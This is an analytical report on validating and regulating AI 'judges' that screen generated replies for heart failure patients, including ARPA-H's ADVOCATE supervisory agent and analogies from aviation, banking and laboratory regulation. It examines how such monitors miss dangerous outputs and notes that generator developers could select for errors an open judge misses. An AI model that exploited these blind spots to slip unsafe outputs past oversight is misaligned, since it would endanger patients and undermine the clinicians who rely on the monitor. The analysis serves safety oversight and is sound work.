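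Monitoring is a poor substitute for testing when errors are rare and deadly. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 drafts could lead to a death, and that the judge misses three of those 10. The auditors would take about nine weeks on average to find the first missed draft, and by then around 19 patients would have received one. A bench test on 59 potentially deadly drafts would almost certainly reveal the problem before any patient was involved. Relying on monitoring instead of testing is much easier to justify for common, less serious errors, and for questions that can be answered only in real use, such as whether the nurse keeps up with the blocked drafts.

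### When the judge is unavailable

The judge can also stop returning verdicts, for instance when the supplier's servers fail. If the software then sends drafts unchecked, patients receive 20 unsafe replies a day instead of two. If it holds every draft, the nurse has to read 1,000 a day instead of 67. At a minute per draft, that takes nearly 17 hours, or about two extra nursing shifts.

Suspending the judge deliberately causes the same problem. A judge whose sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 80% still blocks 160 of every 200 unsafe drafts, so turning it off before the nurses are ready would make patients less safe. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to verify the fallback before release.

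The clinic can rehearse an outage by turning off the judge for an hour on an ordinary Monday, sending every draft to the nurses, and measuring how long patients with warning signs wait for a reply. If the nurses can't keep up, the clinic could pause the assistant during outages, send each patient the fixed message about urgent care, and use fixed rules to put the most worrying messages at the top of the nurses' queue. It could also use a backup judge from another supplier, but the manufacturer has to validate it as thoroughly as the main one.

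### Reporting incidents

Manufacturers already have to report adverse events to the FDA through its Medical Device Reporting program. The American Hospital Association complains that the form has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths but no details specific to AI. The association suggests adding fields for the stability of the algorithm and for differences between the training data and the patients a device serves. A report about a judge would also need to include the judge's verdict and the versions of the judge and the generator, so that investigators can tell which one failed.

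Even with a better form, most of a judge's errors would go unreported. A patient who hears nothing doesn't know that the judge blocked a good reply. When a patient comes to harm, the connection to the judge's error is hard to see. In the earlier example, 3% of patients who write in are hospitalized within a month, and one unsafe reply in 20 leads to an avoidable stay. If each message comes from a different patient, there are 300 hospital stays per 10,000 messages, and the judge's misses cause one of them.

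The admitting doctor has no reason to suspect the assistant in that one case, but the clinic could check the log whenever it learns that a patient who wrote in the past month has been admitted to the hospital. That would be about 30 checks a day, which is feasible if each takes a few minutes.

Incident reports are a good reason to investigate, but they can't measure a judge's error rate. A month with no reports is quite likely whether the judge misses 10% of unsafe drafts or 30%.

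### Who answers for the judge's performance

In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, health care institutions, professional societies and others, according to Arnold & Porter. In October 2026, provider groups told the agency that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

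The American Hospital Association made a similar argument in 2025. It said that hospitals often can't see inside the models they buy, and that some rural and safety-net hospitals don't have the staff to monitor them. The association wants standards for vendors that cover performance metrics, thresholds for further evaluation, and what vendors must tell users.

At the end of October, the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, published its own framework on responsibility for clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organizations distinct responsibilities, and the AMA argues that protecting patients requires each of them to be accountable for its part (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

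Providers are mostly right that developers should be responsible for a judge, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. A nurse can't be responsible for a reply that the judge passed and she never saw, and a single clinic would need months to collect enough unsafe replies to notice a modest decline in the judge's performance. The manufacturer can rerun the fixed set every night and pool audits from all its clinics. Still, the AMA's division of responsibility fits the heart failure assistant better than making developers responsible for everything. The clinic decides how many nurses are on duty and whether medication lists are up to date, and a manufacturer can't prevent harm if nobody reads the blocked drafts all weekend.

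The hospital association also wants the FDA to clarify that monitoring standards don't apply to decision support software that the law excludes from device regulation. It argues that hospitals often build these tools for a particular problem and use them only for a short time. A judge that only sorts drafts for a nurse might qualify for this exclusion, and the clinic would then have to notice for itself if the sorting got worse.

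## Approving one judge for use with many systems

The heart failure judge checks one generator's drafts. A company that sells judges would rather validate its product once and sell it to every clinic, whichever generator the clinic has bought. This could save a lot of labeling. Comparing the judge with a nurse took more than 940 hours of it, so repeating that study for 20 generators would take almost 19,000 hours. But a judge's sensitivity can differ between generators, because it depends on the errors in the drafts and each generator makes different ones.

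### ADVOCATE's supervisory agent

The US government is funding an attempt to build a general-purpose judge. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) runs ADVOCATE, a program to develop AI agents that look after people with heart failure between visits. An agent is AI software that acts as well as advises, for instance by changing a prescription. Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc are each building a clinical agent, and Stanford University is building a supervisory agent to monitor all three. Hughes (2026) reported the awards on September 11 in *ARPA-H to invest $62M to build agentic AI agent for heart care*. The companies have two years from the award to apply to the FDA.

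The supervisory agent is a judge that filters and routes. According to ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the program's solicitation, it will assess each output's risk, accuracy and uncertainty, then let the output proceed or send it to a clinician. It can also switch a clinical agent into a safe mode. ARPA-H wants clinicians to stop having to approve every output, and wants the supervisor to be "disease and agent agnostic" so that it can oversee future agents with other intended uses.

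Stanford's version has three stages, each using more computing power than the one before. A filter looks for outliers, a set of rules screens the outputs, and an auditing agent researches the case and explains its judgment of each claim. If only suspicious outputs reach the auditor, it will not see dangerous replies that look normal. For example, a friendly message that recommends less salt but leaves out the call to the clinic is not an outlier and may not break any rule. If the first two stages forward 70% of such replies and the auditor catches 95% of those, the whole system catches about two-thirds. Testing the auditor alone would not reveal the replies missed by the earlier stages.

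ARPA-H required any team that wanted to build both kinds of agent to submit technically independent proposals, according to its *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. The solicitation also requires independent training, to prevent overfitting and reduce "AI sycophancy". This separation is sensible, although models from unrelated developers still share many errors.

ARPA-H hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as the outside evaluator, so the developers don't grade their own work. The solicitation called for one study with synthetic patients after nine months and another with human users after 21 months. Health systems would then randomize patients to a clinical agent or usual care. Such trials can't isolate the supervisor's contribution unless some patients get a clinical agent without the supervisor.

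The solicitation's numerical targets need clearer definitions. The supervisor's ability to "ascertain accuracy of clinical agent" had to exceed 85% in the first year and 95% in the second, while the clinical agents' serious error rate had to fall below 5% and then 3%. If "accuracy" means how often the supervisor is right about whether an output contains a serious error, a supervisor that approved everything would meet both of its targets if the clinical agents met theirs. Apadula reports in *ARPA-H's ADVOCATE Program* that a later amendment refined the technical expectations and evaluation criteria, so the final targets may differ.

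Success in ADVOCATE would be weak evidence that the supervisor works elsewhere. All three clinical agents treat the same disease, and the plan is for the supervisor's developers to tune it while working with the companies. Even if the developers had never seen the agents, a supervisor that works with only half of comparable agents would have a one in eight chance of working with all three.

Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the program, considers the supervisor the harder part of the project, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. He says the clinical agents focus on heart failure because the FDA "cannot authorize an AI doctor" but can authorize technology that improves outcomes for a defined group of patients. The same reasoning counts against a single supervisor for every disease. If its intended-use statement covered "all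 clinical agents", testers would not know which patients to sample or which errors to look for.

### What existing approvals cover

People already rely on some components and laboratories without retesting them for every use. The arrangements differ in who gives the approval and what ends it:

| What someone approves | Who approves it | For what use | What ends or limits the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
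| A glucose monitor | The FDA | Sending readings to other companies' devices | A significant change to the monitor, or use in a group it doesn't cover |
| A medical device development tool | The FDA | Producing evidence about devices in a stated context | Use outside that context, or new evidence against the tool |
| A software tool in aviation | The authority that certifies the aircraft | Automating a particular step in one project | A change in the tool or in how the project uses it |
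| A bank's model | The bank | A stated business purpose | Poor performance or a new purpose |
| A laboratory's work on a particular test | The federal government, using results from an approved testing program | Testing patients' samples | Repeated failures on test samples |

None of these approvals covers every possible use.

### Glucose monitors that feed other companies' devices

An integrated continuous glucose monitor is a sensor, worn on the body, that sends readings to other devices, including systems that adjust insulin automatically. In March 2018 the FDA placed the first one, Dexcom's G6, in Class II through the De Novo route, so later monitors could use it as a predicate. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets numerical limits for adults, based on a comparison with laboratory blood tests:

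| Monitor's reading | Share that must be close to the blood value | Share that must not be far off |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Over 85% within 15 mg/dL | Over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Over 70% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Over 80% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |

The lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval must exceed each percentage, so a small study needs a better result than a large one. Across the whole range, over 87% of readings must be within 20% of the blood value. The FDA allows no reading in the study to be below 70 when the blood value is above 180, or above 180 when the blood value is below 70. At most 1% of readings may show glucose clearly rising when it is falling fast, and the same limit applies in the other direction.

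The FDA also recognizes the risk that a glucose monitor won't be accurate enough for the device that uses its readings. As part of its remedy, it requires the manufacturer to state in the labeling the monitor's accuracy in five glucose ranges, its rates of false and missed alerts, and the frequency and length of gaps in its data. A company that makes an insulin controller can use these figures to decide whether the monitor is good enough, but the controller still needs its own authorization.

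A regulator could adapt the FDA's rules for glucose monitors to AI judges by setting separate limits for the most dangerous errors and requiring a detailed label. The percentage limits wouldn't work, because "within 15%" requires a scale, and no percentage separates "call the clinic today" from "mention it at your next appointment". The FDA also requires the true glucose value to come from a laboratory method traceable to a higher standard, such as an international reference material. No such method exists for advice, on which physicians often disagree. A study also can't cover every paragraph a generator might write, the way it can cover a monitor's entire range (40 to 400 mg/dL for the G6).

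The analogy is also weak because a new generator changes the text a judge has to assess, while a new insulin controller hardly changes what a monitor measures, which is still glucose in a patient's body. A new generator is therefore more like a new group of patients, or a drug that interferes with the sensor, than a new controller. For these cases, the FDA requires manufacturers to test substances likely to interfere with the monitor, and either show similar accuracy in children or justify leaving them out.

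### Qualifying a judge as a development tool

ARPA-H wants the supervisor to qualify under the FDA's voluntary program for medical device development tools. Through the program, the FDA accepts a method for measuring a device's safety, effectiveness or performance in a stated context of use. Device makers can then use the method in that context without proving again that it works.

The first tool to qualify, in 2017, was the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire, which asks people with heart failure about their symptoms and daily lives. Many companies can use it because it measures how patients are doing, whatever device they have. It covers only one condition, so a supervisor meant to work across diseases would need a far broader context of use. The supervisor would also measure the products, which differ between companies.

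Qualification covers the collection of evidence about devices, not the treatment of patients. In 2024 the FDA qualified an Apple Watch feature for estimating, in clinical studies, how much of the time people have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The FDA had already cleared the feature separately for consumers. ADVOCATE's supervisor would probably also need two kinds of approval, because it both measures the clinical agents and decides which of their outputs reach patients. Qualification could cover its reports to the FDA on how often an agent makes errors. Its live decisions look like a device function, which the FDA might authorize as part of each clinical agent.

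### Tools that miss errors and tools that insert them

Aviation regulators have long had to decide how far to trust software that checks other software. In 2011, RTCA, an American standards organization, published DO-330, a standard for qualifying such tools. Developers use it alongside DO-178C, the standard for software on aircraft. A tool needs qualification only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. By the same logic, a judge that only sorted drafts for a nurse who read them all would not need qualification.

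The required rigor, from level 1 (the strictest) to level 5, depends on how badly the aircraft's software could fail and on what the tool could do wrong. The table gives the levels for software whose failure could cause a crash. The comparisons with judges are an interpretation.

| What the tool could do wrong | Level | Comparable judge |
|---|---|---|
| Insert an error, because its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | 1 | A ranker whose first choice goes straight to the patient |
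| Miss an error, when its results also justify dropping other checks | 4 | A filter for dose changes that leads the clinic to stop reviewing replies altogether |
| Miss an error, with the other checks still in place | 5 | A filter for dose changes, with nurses still checking everything else |

The strictest level seems right for a ranker because it can make the advice patients receive less safe than the generator's own, though a manufacturer could object that a ranker writes nothing and so can only miss errors. That level also seems right for ADVOCATE's supervisor if it can change a clinical agent's settings, as envisaged in the solicitation. At a minimum, the supervisor resembles the level 4 tool, since ARPA-H wants it to replace routine review by clinicians.

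Under DO-330, a developer qualifies a tool for a particular project, not for general use, and the certification authority considers the evidence when it approves that project's software. Vendors sell ready-made packages of evidence, but the developer still has to show that the package fits how the project uses the tool. DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C, was stricter in that it allowed only deterministic tools to qualify. Many AI judges would fail that requirement, because their verdicts can vary between runs.

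### Validation by each bank

Banks are responsible for validating the models they use. The current guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three federal agencies issued on April 17 to replace guidance from 2011. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. A bank that buys a model should have it validated, by its own staff or by outsiders, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. If the bank extends the model to a new purpose, it should consider further analysis.

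Under these principles, a vendor's tests would be only the start of a judge's validation. Suppose a bank buys a judge that a vendor has tested on a mortgage assistant, and uses it to check an assistant that explains overdraft fees. The bank would need to test the judge on drafts about overdraft fees, including drafts with the errors that assistant makes.

Bank supervisors don't currently require this. Their model risk guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, which they consider too new and fast-changing. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of such AI.

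In November the OCC published a framework for its own examiners on banks' use of "super intelligence," its new term for AI, and announced it in *Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the framework (OCC, 2026), uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation and tighter limits on autonomy, and the technology's sophistication matters less. For example, a simple agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. But the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

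Under the April guidance, banks should also consider the combined risk of models that rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. That risk is a good reason not to depend on a single judge. ARPA-H hopes its supervisor will become the industry standard. If it does, but doesn't recognize tight shoes as a warning sign, patients of every company that uses it will be exposed to the same mistake.

ARPA-H also strongly prefers the supervisor to be open source, which would let outside researchers look for its faults. But generator developers could also run it as often as they liked and select for the errors it misses, so a sequestered test set is even more important when the judge is open.

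### Testing each installation, as laboratories do

A judge can also fail because a clinic has installed it badly. American clinical laboratories face a similar problem, since a good test can give bad results when staff run it carelessly, so federal rules require proficiency testing. For most of the tests these rules cover, an approved program sends each laboratory five samples three times a year. Staff must treat them like patients' samples and may not compare results with another laboratory before the deadline. A laboratory usually needs to get at least four of the five right. If it fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, it may have to stop offering the test.

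An outside evaluator could likewise send each clinic patient messages and drafts with known answers. This would quickly reveal a clinic where medication lists never reach the judge. But five cases per round are too few to measure sensitivity. If all five drafts are unsafe and a judge must catch at least four to pass, a judge with 90% sensitivity will pass 92% of the time, and one with 70% sensitivity will pass 53% of the time. With three rounds a year, the weaker judge has only a 46% chance of failing two or more.

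Proficiency testing programs may also use the participating laboratories' average result as the right answer. That would be a mistake with AI judges, because a judge that detected a danger the others missed would lose points.

### Extra evidence for a general-purpose judge

The manufacturer should first test the judge on withheld generators, whose outputs its developers have never seen. These generators should come from different model families, include weaker models, and cover every disease and language in the intended use. ADVOCATE could try this on a small scale if Johns Hopkins withheld one clinical agent's outputs from Stanford until the evaluation. Stanford could still build the connection between the two systems using dummy messages.

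The number of generators matters as well as the number of drafts. Suppose a regulator wants the judge to show at least 80% sensitivity with each of ten withheld generators. If its true sensitivity is 90% with all of them, each test needs about 160 unsafe drafts for the judge to have an 80% chance of passing all ten. When 2% of drafts are unsafe, that means labeling 80,000 drafts, which would take three clinicians a combined 4,000 hours. A judge that falls short with one generator in five would still have about a one in ten chance of passing. Adding known unsafe drafts would reduce the number of drafts to label, but it wouldn't make the ten generators more representative. They also provide less evidence if several of them use the same underlying model.

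The manufacturer could also use these tests to check predictions. Like a glucose monitor's label, the judge's label could break down accuracy, in this case by type of error. The heart failure judge catches 98% of obvious errors and 58% of subtle ones, so it should catch 78% of a new generator's unsafe drafts if half contain obvious errors and half contain subtle ones. The evaluator then measures the actual rate on, say, 200 unsafe drafts, with a margin of error of about 6 points. A result near 78% would suggest that the label is useful for generators the manufacturer hasn't tested. If the result is 60%, the new generator's errors differ in some way the label doesn't capture, and the manufacturer has no basis for claiming that the judge works with untested systems. Several successful predictions would be better evidence of generality than a high average score.

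The outside evaluator should have no stake in the judge or the generators, and someone other than the manufacturer should choose it, as ARPA-H did for ADVOCATE. In that program, the evaluator also helps to develop the performance measures and makes virtual site visits to check on progress. This is reasonable for research, but for an approval, a regulator would do better to have different people advise the developers and grade the results. The regulator would also need a way to get withheld generators from companies that may be reluctant to lend them. Confidentiality agreements would help, and so might a rule that a generator can't appear on a judge's list of compatible systems until its maker has provided it for testing.

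That list would define what the approval covers. It would name each generator version the manufacturer has tested with the judge, the patients and languages covered, and whether the judge may filter, rank or route. Drafts from any unlisted version would go to a nurse. An updated generator would come off the list until the judge passed another test, unless an authorized change control plan already covered the update.

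Adding a generator needn't require repeating the full validation. Once a judge has done well on withheld generators, a shorter test could confirm that it doesn't do much worse on a new one. Showing that sensitivity is above 75%, when it is really 90%, takes about 42 unsafe drafts. If 2% of drafts are unsafe, as is usual, that means labeling 2,100 drafts, which takes 105 clinician-hours, about a ninth of the time needed for the comparison with a nurse. The short test would miss modest declines, so the clinic would have to audit more often at first. The manufacturer would also have to repeat any test for potentially deadly errors in full, because a typical set of 42 unsafe drafts would include only about two that could lead to a death.
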